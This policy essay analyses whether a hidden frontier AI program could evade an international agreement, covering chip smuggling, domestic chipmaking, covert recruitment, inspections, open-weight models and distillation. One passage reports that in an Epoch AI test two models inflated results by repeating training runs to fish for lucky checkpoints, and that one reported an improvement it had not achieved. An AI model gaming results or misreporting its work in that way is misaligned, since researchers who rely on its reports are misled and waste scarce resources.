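*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024. That is the median estimate, and the range runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Grunewald and Fist started from reported cases, guessed how many smuggling operations existed and how many chips each moved, and ran their model many times with different plausible inputs. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found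 132 listings for restricted chips. The advertised stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though they call this data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. The median would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

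Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways and combined the results. The first estimate starts with chips leaving lawful supply chains. Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI reduces to account for false claims and failed shipments, then scales up for undetected smuggling. This gives a median of 530,000. The second estimate starts with sellers inside China. It assumes that 38 to 150 of them operated in 2024, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who bypassed them. This gives 700,000.

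The two results are close, but both depend on guesses about what investigators and journalists missed. Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of diversion has been detected, a range it based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 of the alleged chips actually arrived (an invented figure), the true total would be just under 190,000 at 80% detection and 1.5 million at 10%.

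Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Some of the gap could also come from differences in how the two customs services classify goods.

These totals cover many buyers, not one program. A seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. At 250 per order, a covert program would need 400 orders to collect 100,000 chips, and any of those orders might expose it. A government could instead requisition smuggled chips already in the country. Inspectors would start from sales records, which would not include those chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of their number is higher than the top of Scher's range for all the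 chips inspectors would miss.

### What prosecutors have proved

Two cases account for about 90% of the alleged chips in Epoch AI's count, and prosecutors have proved little of either. The evidence is firmer in a smaller case. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling, after they and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $25,000 each, that is about 6,400 chips, but Epoch AI counts only 1,776 as having reached China, a figure from the plea deal. The department also announced charges, then unproven, against two other men.

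In the largest case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people linked to the American company Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of its servers (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Sun's plea doesn't establish how many servers reached China. In the March indictment, prosecutors explicitly claim that $510 million worth did, although Epoch AI infers from other passages that they believe at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

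The second-largest case in Epoch AI's count concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the other 50,000 went to China. On December 8, 2026, prosecutors charged the Chinese executive Shuwei Shao, along with Liaw and another former Super Micro official, with conspiring to divert servers to China. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that there were more than 1,000 servers and that some were for Megaspeed.

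Public documents show much smaller quantities. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, reported in September that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, in about six months. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that reached Hong Kong and China through other Asian countries between 2023 and 2025. Together these are worth less than 1% of the value in the Super Micro case. The findings come from procurement and trade records, not convictions, and C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the true volume.

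### What illicit buyers pay

Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, but the markup varies. In one reported deal, about 2,000 chips worth $50 million sold for $103 million. In another, 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a markup of 28%. At double the manufacturer's price, 100,000 H100s would cost $5 billion instead of $2.5 billion. A large state could afford that, but a cartel or a small company would struggle to.

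The markup would probably be higher under an agreement. Chinese buyers have often had a legal alternative, such as the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls. When the United States restricted the H20 too, from April to July 2025, smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips, according to the *Financial Times*. Gray-market demand appeared to fall once H20 sales were legal again.

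Enforcement budgets have also been small. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit in just three reported cases, while the Commerce Department's export-control office had about $55 million a year for enforcement. Governments that feared superintelligence would presumably spend more.

### Making chips at home

A country with its own chip industry would depend less on smugglers. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and they are slower. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's total output of computing power in 2026 at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. In the longer report that they summarize, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips that year, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's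 AI Chip Deficit* gives a similar share, 4%, even though it assumes a higher Huawei output of two million chips.

Huawei's small share of the world's computing would reassure lawful developers worried about falling behind more than anyone looking for a covert program, because a tenth of Huawei's output would still be 88,000 H100-equivalents a year.

Much of that output depends on foreign parts. An AI chip combines processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that feed data to the dies. Analysts who took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

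Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026, about 510,000 need stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese companies can supply, so they suit only some kinds of work. The remaining 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make around one million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's output. Losing foreign memory would therefore slow China's wider AI industry much more than a covert program that had first claim on the remaining chips.

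Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows how many of these chips a large site needs. In their November 2026 comparison, Cottier and Bye estimate that it runs about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, yet has only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They estimate that Horinger had taken about 11% of all 910Cs sold through August. An inspector with access to Huawei's sales records could hardly overlook that many missing chips.

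### Why a secret chip factory is harder than a secret data center

After one large delivery of chips, a data center mainly needs electricity, cooling and repairs, while a chip factory needs rare machines and a constant supply of materials, parts and experienced engineers. One factory would not be enough, because different plants usually make the processors and the memory, and joining them in a finished chip is another difficult step.

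China's chipmakers have trouble making advanced AI chips even when they work openly. SMIC, which makes dies for Huawei, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does, because export controls deny it the best lithography machines. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese replacements for those machines until after 2030. Larger dies can make up some of the difference, but they are more likely to contain a defect, so the factory has to discard a larger share of them. A small secret plant would have less practice than SMIC and would probably discard an even larger share.

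A government would find it easier to take chips from a declared factory, because a covert program needs few chips by industrial standards. An Ascend 950, Huawei's newest chip, is about half as fast as an H100 and contains two dies of about 400 square millimeters each. A standard silicon wafer fits roughly 140 of these dies. If half of them worked (an invented figure), 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 5,700 wafers. For comparison, China's largest memory maker was expected to be starting 30,000 wafers a month for HBM alone by the end of 2026. Scher's proposed factory checks address the risk of a government diverting chips this way.

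### Keeping a fixed stock running

A program that could neither buy nor make more chips would have to maintain the ones it had. How quickly it would lose them is uncertain, but Meta's Llama 3 training run gives a rough upper limit. If every interruption to that run had permanently destroyed one chip, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of about 17% a year. The real rate was surely lower, because technicians can repair many faults.

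The Meta run, at less than two months, was too short to show how chips age. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022, so nobody has yet seen how many survive ten years of heavy use. Chips might fail more often as they get older, or the weak ones might fail early and leave a more reliable stock. If a program lost 10% of its remaining chips every year, it would have 59% of the original stock after five years and 35% after ten. It could strip broken servers for spare parts, but power supplies, cables and cooling pumps also wear out, and a shortage of any of them could idle working chips.

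A covert program would also have trouble getting help from the manufacturer. In a press report that Epoch AI quotes, a Chinese broker's $120 million order for 2,400 H100s was so large that Nvidia required its own staff to inspect the installation. An owner who must hide the chips can't accept such a visit. A state could order its own chipmaker to help, but even expert support doesn't always succeed. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a training run even with Huawei engineers helping, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

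Software is part of the problem. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. Software can matter as much as hardware, since the program that runs a finished model can change a chip's useful output by more than a factor of ten. A covert program could use published improvements, but some updates might help inspectors. CNAS recommends that chip designers add software that lets owners prove a chip is not in China. If chipmakers include something similar in updates, a covert program might have to keep using old software.

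While a hidden stock shrank, lawful developers might be adding chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grew at that rate, a program that started with 2% of it and kept the same chips would have about 0.13% after three years. If the program also lost 10% of its chips each year, it would have about 0.09%, so the growth of everyone else's stock would matter far more than wear.

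Wear matters more when the aim is to reach a fixed capability level, but how much it matters depends on how fast algorithms improve. The hypothetical program described earlier had a hundredth of the computing power it needed. If algorithms improved threefold a year, losing 10% of its chips annually would add only about five months to its four-year wait. If they improved a third as fast, or about 44% a year, the same losses would add about five years to a twelve-year wait.

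## Recruiting and keeping researchers in secret

A program with a fixed stock of chips depends on better algorithms, and therefore on the researchers who find them. The slower rate of improvement in the last example is based on Scher's gut estimate that algorithms would improve only a third as fast without the field's top 500 researchers. Little public evidence supports that estimate.

### How few people matter

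The narrowest count, from MIRI, is 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Looser definitions include the roughly 70,000 people who attend the leading AI conferences, or the roughly one million who work for relevant hardware companies. Scher (2026) estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that tens of thousands of people matter to frontier development.

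Scher's guess implies that researchers contribute very unequally. If 500 people out of 5,000 produce two-thirds of the progress, each contributes on average 18 times as much as one of the others. If the real pool is 30,000, the ratio is nearly 120. The guess is also about what would happen if those 500 stopped working, which is different from what a violator would gain by hiring them. They might achieve much less without the thousands of engineers who now build their tools and run their experiments.

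China's experience suggests that the critical group changes over time. DeepSeek came close to the frontier with a team trained almost entirely in China. Many of the country's elite AI specialists emerged only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, according to a September Bloomberg report recounted in Ukrainian in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). A list of 500 names drawn up when an agreement began could therefore be out of date within four years. But those specialists trained at companies that were free to do frontier work on large numbers of chips, and a strict agreement would end that kind of training.

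### What secrecy does to hiring

A covert program can't advertise, so it has to approach people one at a time, and most of them would probably refuse. Scher expects that making frontier research a crime would cut the total effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. For a field of 30,000 researchers, that would leave the equivalent of 300 to 3,000. He calls the estimate speculative. It fits companies and criminal groups better than states, because a government running its own covert program would not prosecute its recruits, and many of them might see the work as patriotic.

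The program would also have to reject people it couldn't trust. Foreign citizens and people with close ties abroad would be obvious risks, but they may include some of the best candidates. Vetting takes time, and some of its tools are poor. The CIA and NSA give all their personnel polygraph tests, which scientists have not established are reliable for screening. Scher proposes that governments run sting operations in which investigators pose as recruiters for illegal projects. Real recruiters would then have to worry that researchers would suspect a trap and report the offer.

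People who join can't publish, present results or describe their achievements to a later employer. An academic loses more by this than an engineer at a company that already keeps its methods secret, but even the engineer has colleagues who know what he has done. A sponsor can offer money in place of public credit. If 500 researchers each cost $2 million a year (an invented figure), the annual bill would be $1 billion, which a great power could afford more easily than a cartel. Large payments could also expose the program. Scher suggests that intelligence agencies look for signs of hiring in financial records.

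People also notice when well-known researchers disappear. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb. If 300 of the 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies left for undisclosed jobs, former colleagues would surely notice. An inspector could infer less from missing publications than Flyorov did, because AI companies already withhold much of their research. An inspector could infer even less under an agreement that stopped most frontier research, because thousands of people would have a lawful reason to publish nothing.

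Isolation makes the remaining staff less productive. They can read other people's papers, but they can't ask an outside specialist why a training run keeps failing. Compartmentalization also slows debugging. A model that performs badly may have a fault in its data, code or hardware, and an engineer who can see only one of these may spend weeks looking in the wrong place. Giving everyone full access would speed up the work, but any one of them could then expose the whole program or object to it.

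The risk of exposure grows with the number of employees. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance of revealing the program in a given year, independently of the others. With 100 people, the chance that at least one reveals it is about 10% a year. With 500, it is about 39% a year and 92% over five years. The 0.1% is invented, and a program with loyal, carefully chosen staff might do much better. But technicians, guards, suppliers and relatives can talk too, so the number of people who could expose the program is larger than the research team.

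### Travel limits in China

Some governments already impose one of these burdens, travel limits, on researchers who work openly. By May 2026, Chinese agencies had begun requiring important AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before traveling abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that employers were also asking top researchers to hand over their passports, a practice that began at DeepSeek. InternetUA reports that by late September the approval requirement covered the spouses and children of some executives, and that officials planned to extend it to more people.

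These accounts all come from Bloomberg's anonymous sources, but published rules are consistent with them. Since September 15, China has been able to bar citizens from leaving if they break technology export or import rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Senior officials and state executives with access to confidential information have faced limits on private travel for much longer, according to Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026).

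China's travel limits on AI researchers reduce its covert penalty, because that penalty counts only what secrecy adds. If a researcher at DeepSeek already needs permission to attend a conference abroad, a secret job would restrict him less than it would restrict an American. His absence from foreign conferences would also reveal less to an inspector. The limits are not evidence of a covert program, since the stated concern is that technology and talent will leave the country, and the companies involved are well known.

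heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* warns that the policy could backfire, and Bloomberg's September story suggested that ambitious specialists might move abroad early in their careers, before the limits applied to them. A government could probably keep its current experts by force and still lose some of the next generation.

### How inspectors would watch researchers

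Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 ways to verify or support limits on AI research. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would work best against covert projects. His model for rewarding informants is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An agreement could also promise asylum to an informant's whole family. That might matter more than money in a country that controls the family's travel, although the family would still have to get out.

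Inspectors could interview researchers and officials, with the researcher's own government overseeing the conversation to prevent abuse. They could also search buildings and computers under international warrants. Researchers tend to write down their ideas and results, so a search might find records of their work. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff, and it lets member states demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. No state has ever demanded such an inspection, so its value against a determined government is unknown.

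Researchers at known AI organizations would face closer supervision. Resident auditors could work beside them, software could monitor their work computers, and the strictest version would confine them to secure rooms without personal devices. Scher also suggests that several employees regularly sign statements that no banned research is under way, but he concedes that this would not stop a highly competent violator. These measures would make it harder for a government to use a declared company as a cover for secret work, but they would not help find a group of young engineers who had never worked at one.

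Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programs, because data centers and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. Many experiments need few chips, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster as small as eight H100-equivalents. He is uncertain how well verification would work. He also warns that governments could use some verification tools for political repression, which gives even honest governments a reason to refuse them.

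### Whether AI agents can replace the staff

A program could avoid many of these difficulties if AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, did the research. Anthropic estimated that in August 2026 its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development and collaborated on more than 90%. Claude did none of it with full autonomy, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story on KSL.

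Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in July, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). To lead a task, the AI must do most of it from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. Anthropic's models may overrate their own contribution, but generous grading alone is unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

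*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the human paper or could use the internet, and each had 3,000 chip-hours for experiments. Sixteen chips, which MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, could supply that in about eight days. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although the model reported an improvement.

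Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance. Fable 5 wrote that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A covert program with few experts would have trouble catching such errors, and every false success would waste scarce chip time. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored higher but seems to have reproduced the human method from its training data. In a separate test of AI agents as researchers, Prime Intellect found large differences between models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

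The two results are compatible because most of a laboratory's work consists of tasks that are already defined. Agents can take over many of these while people continue to choose the questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in late November, describes the same division of labor: agents write code and run experiments, and people set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

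Even this partial help speeds up research. After examining Anthropic's progress for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the company now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for about 80% of the speed-up (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

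Today's agents therefore reduce the number of people a covert program needs, but not to zero. If all Anthropic's tasks took equal effort and the ones that Claude leads took no human time, a team of 370 could do the work of 500. This calculation leaves out Claude's help with other tasks and assumes that the program has a model as good as Anthropic's. Agents are most useful for coding and running experiments, so the people the program would still need are the experienced researchers whom inspectors would watch most closely.

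### From scarce people to scarce chips

That protection may not last. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which a company of 100 people uses AI agents to do the work of 10,000 or more. At the invented leak rate used above, a program of 10,000 people would almost certainly be exposed within a year, while one of 100 would have about a 90% chance of staying hidden. The agents have no careers to protect and no families abroad, and a program can copy a good one as many times as its hardware allows.

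But every copy needs computing power. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to KSL. If one H100-equivalent could run five agents (another invented figure), running that many would take 6,000 H100-equivalents. That is 60% of the hidden stock at the low end of Scher's range, but little more than 1% at the high end. Chips that are running agents can't train models or test ideas at the same time, so a small program would have to choose between more agents and more experiments.

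It is unclear how much extra researchers help when chips are short. Suppose AI agents give a program ten times as much research labor, but it has no more chips for experiments. If labor can partly make up for missing experiments, and the two matter equally, progress might speed up by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.2. If every advance has to be tested on chips that are already fully used, progress would not speed up at all. Scher notes that studies disagree about how tight this bottleneck is and that nobody has settled the matter publicly.

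Scher argues that whistleblowers and interviews would lose much of their value once research is automated, because a violator would need only chips and few people would be left to talk. Monitoring AI agents would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people, but inspectors could do it only on chips they had already found. He would therefore try to stop anyone from building models that can automate research, or at least stop such models from spreading. He doubts that AI companies' security could keep a well-resourced state from stealing one.

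## What a hidden program can take from open research and open-weight models

A covert program can get a great deal from other developers without the risk of stealing a model. Its researchers can read every published paper, copy open code and download public models, while publishing nothing of their own. Lawful developers would be helping the program without knowing it existed.

Access to published research reduces the covert penalty, because a program that gets most of its methods from outside loses less when its own researchers have to work in isolation. This access isn't an advantage of hiding, since the same actor could read the same papers while working openly.

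### Papers and code

Even a very good laboratory borrows most of its methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) of MIRI traced 17 innovations used in pretraining DeepSeek-V3 and found that DeepSeek had developed only five. The other 12 came from companies and universities in six countries. Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work, so DeepSeek's share may be even smaller.

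Readers of a paper also learn which idea worked without having to test the ones that didn't. Papers are less helpful for learning the practical skill of keeping thousands of chips running, and the leading companies leave many of their methods unpublished.

If an agreement stopped publication, papers already published would still be available. Scher's post for MIRI proposes a list of approved techniques for larger training runs on monitored chips, which by default would include all the major methods known today. A covert program could use everything on that list and would lose only what other people discovered afterward.

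### Starting from an open-weight model

An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, saves a hidden program computation as well as research. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is nearly six times the limit in MIRI's draft, and a program running 1,000 H100-equivalents at half speed would need more than two months to do that much computation. The program could download the model instead and use its chips during those months for reinforcement learning or running research agents.

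Running such a model takes few chips. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would just fit in the memory of 16 H100s, the number MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored.

In the most recent measurement, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available commercial models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that scores models from different years on a common scale. For each open model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available commercial model had matched its score. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score overall, 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a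 better open model. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Most other methods give a longer lag. Epoch AI's own index showed an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. In April, CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. On hacking skills, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the leading open model that far behind the commercial frontier in October. An earlier test, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

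The choice of test may explain some of the spread. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train models for a public test, either deliberately or because its questions end up in the training data, so the private results are probably the better guide to real ability.

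All these figures compare open models with released commercial models. Kokotajlo estimated in 2025 that companies announce new capabilities three to nine months after achieving them. If that is still true, a covert program starting from the best open model would be six months to a year and a half behind the companies' most advanced internal systems.

The weights also don't show how a model was trained. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that none of 16 notable open releases came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A covert program could adapt a model it had downloaded, but it would have to work out much of the method itself to build a better one from scratch.

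No agreement could take back the models already released. UK AISI points out that anyone can keep and redistribute copies, and run them where nobody is monitoring. Under Plan A, the lawful frontier would keep advancing, so a ban on new releases would make a hidden program fall further behind. Under MIRI's draft, the lawful frontier would stop advancing, so a program that had downloaded the best open model would start only months behind, and the gap would not grow even if the program did nothing.

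### Distillation from commercial models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar text. This saves much of the work of writing good examples and finding good answers by trial and error.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named the same three laboratories along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies assert that the six extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that this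 significantly shortened development and cut its cost. Shortly before planned talks between the two countries, ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that China had dismissed the claims.

The accusers have an interest in export policy. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) asks for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, and argues that together they could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic also competes with Chinese companies that sell cheaper models. Its figure of 16 million exchanges is fairly credible because it can count exchanges on its own service, but how much they helped is much less certain. Anthropic has since named seven laboratories, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's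 AI sector as a whole.

The quantities suggest that distillation can supplement pretraining but not replace it. Covenant-72B, a modest model by current standards, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, hundreds of times more than a few billion. The blogger thezvi judged Moonshot's Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and thought the company was closer to the frontier in the later stages of training than in pretraining (*On Kimi K3*).

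A model distilled from another model's answers may also fail at tasks where those answers help least. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was well below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks, although it was the best open model yet. It could not solve the hardest levels of a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may be the reason, but a shortage of chips could have the same effect.

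If commercial developers stopped others from distilling their models, open-weight models would probably fall further behind, because the companies that release the best ones are among those accused of doing so. The three-month lag therefore depends partly on access to commercial models, which an agreement could restrict. A covert program could still distill from any open model on its own chips, where no provider would notice. MIRI's draft would also keep today's commercial models in service, but a program that copied them could only reach about their level.

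### Stolen methods and models

Theft could supply unpublished methods and unreleased models, which no lawful channel offers. Stolen parameters would be more useful than stolen methods, because a covert program could run the most advanced system in existence as soon as it had enough chips, without waiting for its release and then for an open equivalent. Stolen methods would take longer to use, because engineers would have to make them work on different hardware without the colleagues who had developed them.

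A single theft wouldn't give the program later improvements, though, so it would fall further behind as frontier developers built better models. The theft would be far more serious if the stolen model could do AI research well, because the program could then improve the model without recruiting many experts.

The two proposed agreements would leave different things worth stealing. Under Plan A, only trained parameters and some data would still be secret. MIRI's draft would stop companies from making new frontier models, but they would still need to guard their existing unreleased models, possibly for decades.

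### Does useful research need many chips?

A program that can discover less for itself depends more on other people's research. Scher's figure, that about two-thirds of recent innovations were developed with less computing speed than 16 H100s provide, comes from Barnett's study of 36 pretraining innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 or Meta's Llama 3. For each innovation, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total FLOP of the experiments and the combined speed of the chips. The inventors of the transformer used eight older chips that were together less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Half the innovations would have been possible on eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

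The two-thirds figure is weaker than it looks, because Barnett's table gives chip speeds for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Of those 23, 16 needed no more than 16 H100s. The other 13 innovations include ten of the twelve that took more than 10^22 FLOP, and large experiments tend to run on large clusters. Total FLOP gives firmer support, because Barnett could estimate it or call it negligible for all 36 innovations, and two-thirds took less than 10^22. But only one of the eight innovations from 2024 took less than that.

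Barnett also finds that the compute used to develop a typical innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that growth continued until 2028, the median innovation would take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. A group with 16 chips could hardly compete, but a state with 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents could still finish the experiments for one such innovation in a little over a day.

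The study probably understates the resources that research requires. It leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and everything companies keep secret. It also counts each innovation equally, so a minor refinement weighs as much as the transformer. But Barnett expects researchers with few chips to run smaller experiments and give up on bad ideas sooner.

Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed individual innovations from small models and measured how much more computing the models then needed to reach the same prediction error. Together, all the changes they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold.

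Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they compared designs at different sizes. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing than the LSTM, an older kind of language model, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical run for a notable model in 2023, gives a factor of 352. A better rule for balancing model size against training text adds a factor of 3.7 at that scale. These two changes account for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. For a run of only 10^16 FLOP, all the progress might come to a factor of 20.

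That is a long extrapolation, because the study's largest transformer had 29 million parameters and a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would suit one more than 300 times as large. The study's total is also 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and its data end in 2023, before most of the progress in reinforcement learning.

The transformer fits both studies, because it took little computing to discover and became far more valuable as companies trained larger models. Anthropic goes further in *2028* and argues that the search for better algorithms itself takes a lot of computing, so a lead in chips becomes a lead in methods. Barnett's data suggest that discoveries increasingly require this much computing, though many older ones did not.

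Scale-dependence would hardly stop a covert program from benefiting from known methods. With 10,000 H100-equivalents at half speed, it would pass 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in about 22 minutes. It would be at a disadvantage with future methods that helped only in runs larger than it could manage. It would also have trouble recognizing them, since Gundlach and colleagues warn that a great improvement may look ordinary in a small experiment. A lawful project with millions of chips could find out which ideas work at scale. If it published the results, the covert program could skip the experiments it was least able to run.

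### Whether to publish

Kokotajlo wants publication mainly because it lets outsiders check a developer's claims about safety. UK AISI adds that some safety research, including its own, requires access to a model's parameters. But the Plan A team's rough guesses imply that publication would help hidden programs a great deal. The calculation here assumes that lawful projects make their algorithms 100 times more efficient and that the team's leak rates apply on a logarithmic scale. A hidden program's algorithms would then improve about 22-fold if the projects published (a 67% leak rate), 9-fold if their researchers worked behind a security barrier but went home at night (47%), and 2-fold if the researchers stayed inside (14%).

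In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, the reader who wanted penalties for sharing discoveries argued that such restrictions can last. The United States has limited what experts may publish about military radar since the Second World War, and its limits on publishing about nuclear weapons are stricter. He would allow only researchers with a security clearance to learn advanced methods, and make it a serious crime for them to pass the knowledge on. He expected critics to say this would drastically slow AI research, but he considered the slowdown most of the benefit.

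He conceded that if Washington kept its discoveries from other governments, they would invest more in their own research. To address this, he proposed keeping Chinese officials and researchers in American laboratories at all times, and Americans in Chinese ones. He offered no solution to the objection that either government could then use a breakthrough in secret. He said only that any delay gives humanity more time to find a way out, though he could not predict what it would be.

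One member of the Plan A team worried about how such restrictions would affect public debate, but was still open to them if the political will appeared and someone found a way to reduce the harm.

Their disagreement is largely about whether anyone should keep building more capable models. The reader wanted a complete ban, but admitted that the case for public information is stronger if a ban never comes. Under MIRI's draft, outsiders would have no new frontier models to assess, so publishing capabilities research would do little for safety but would still give hidden programs ideas. Plan A would let companies keep building such models, and secrecy would leave their safety claims largely unchecked.

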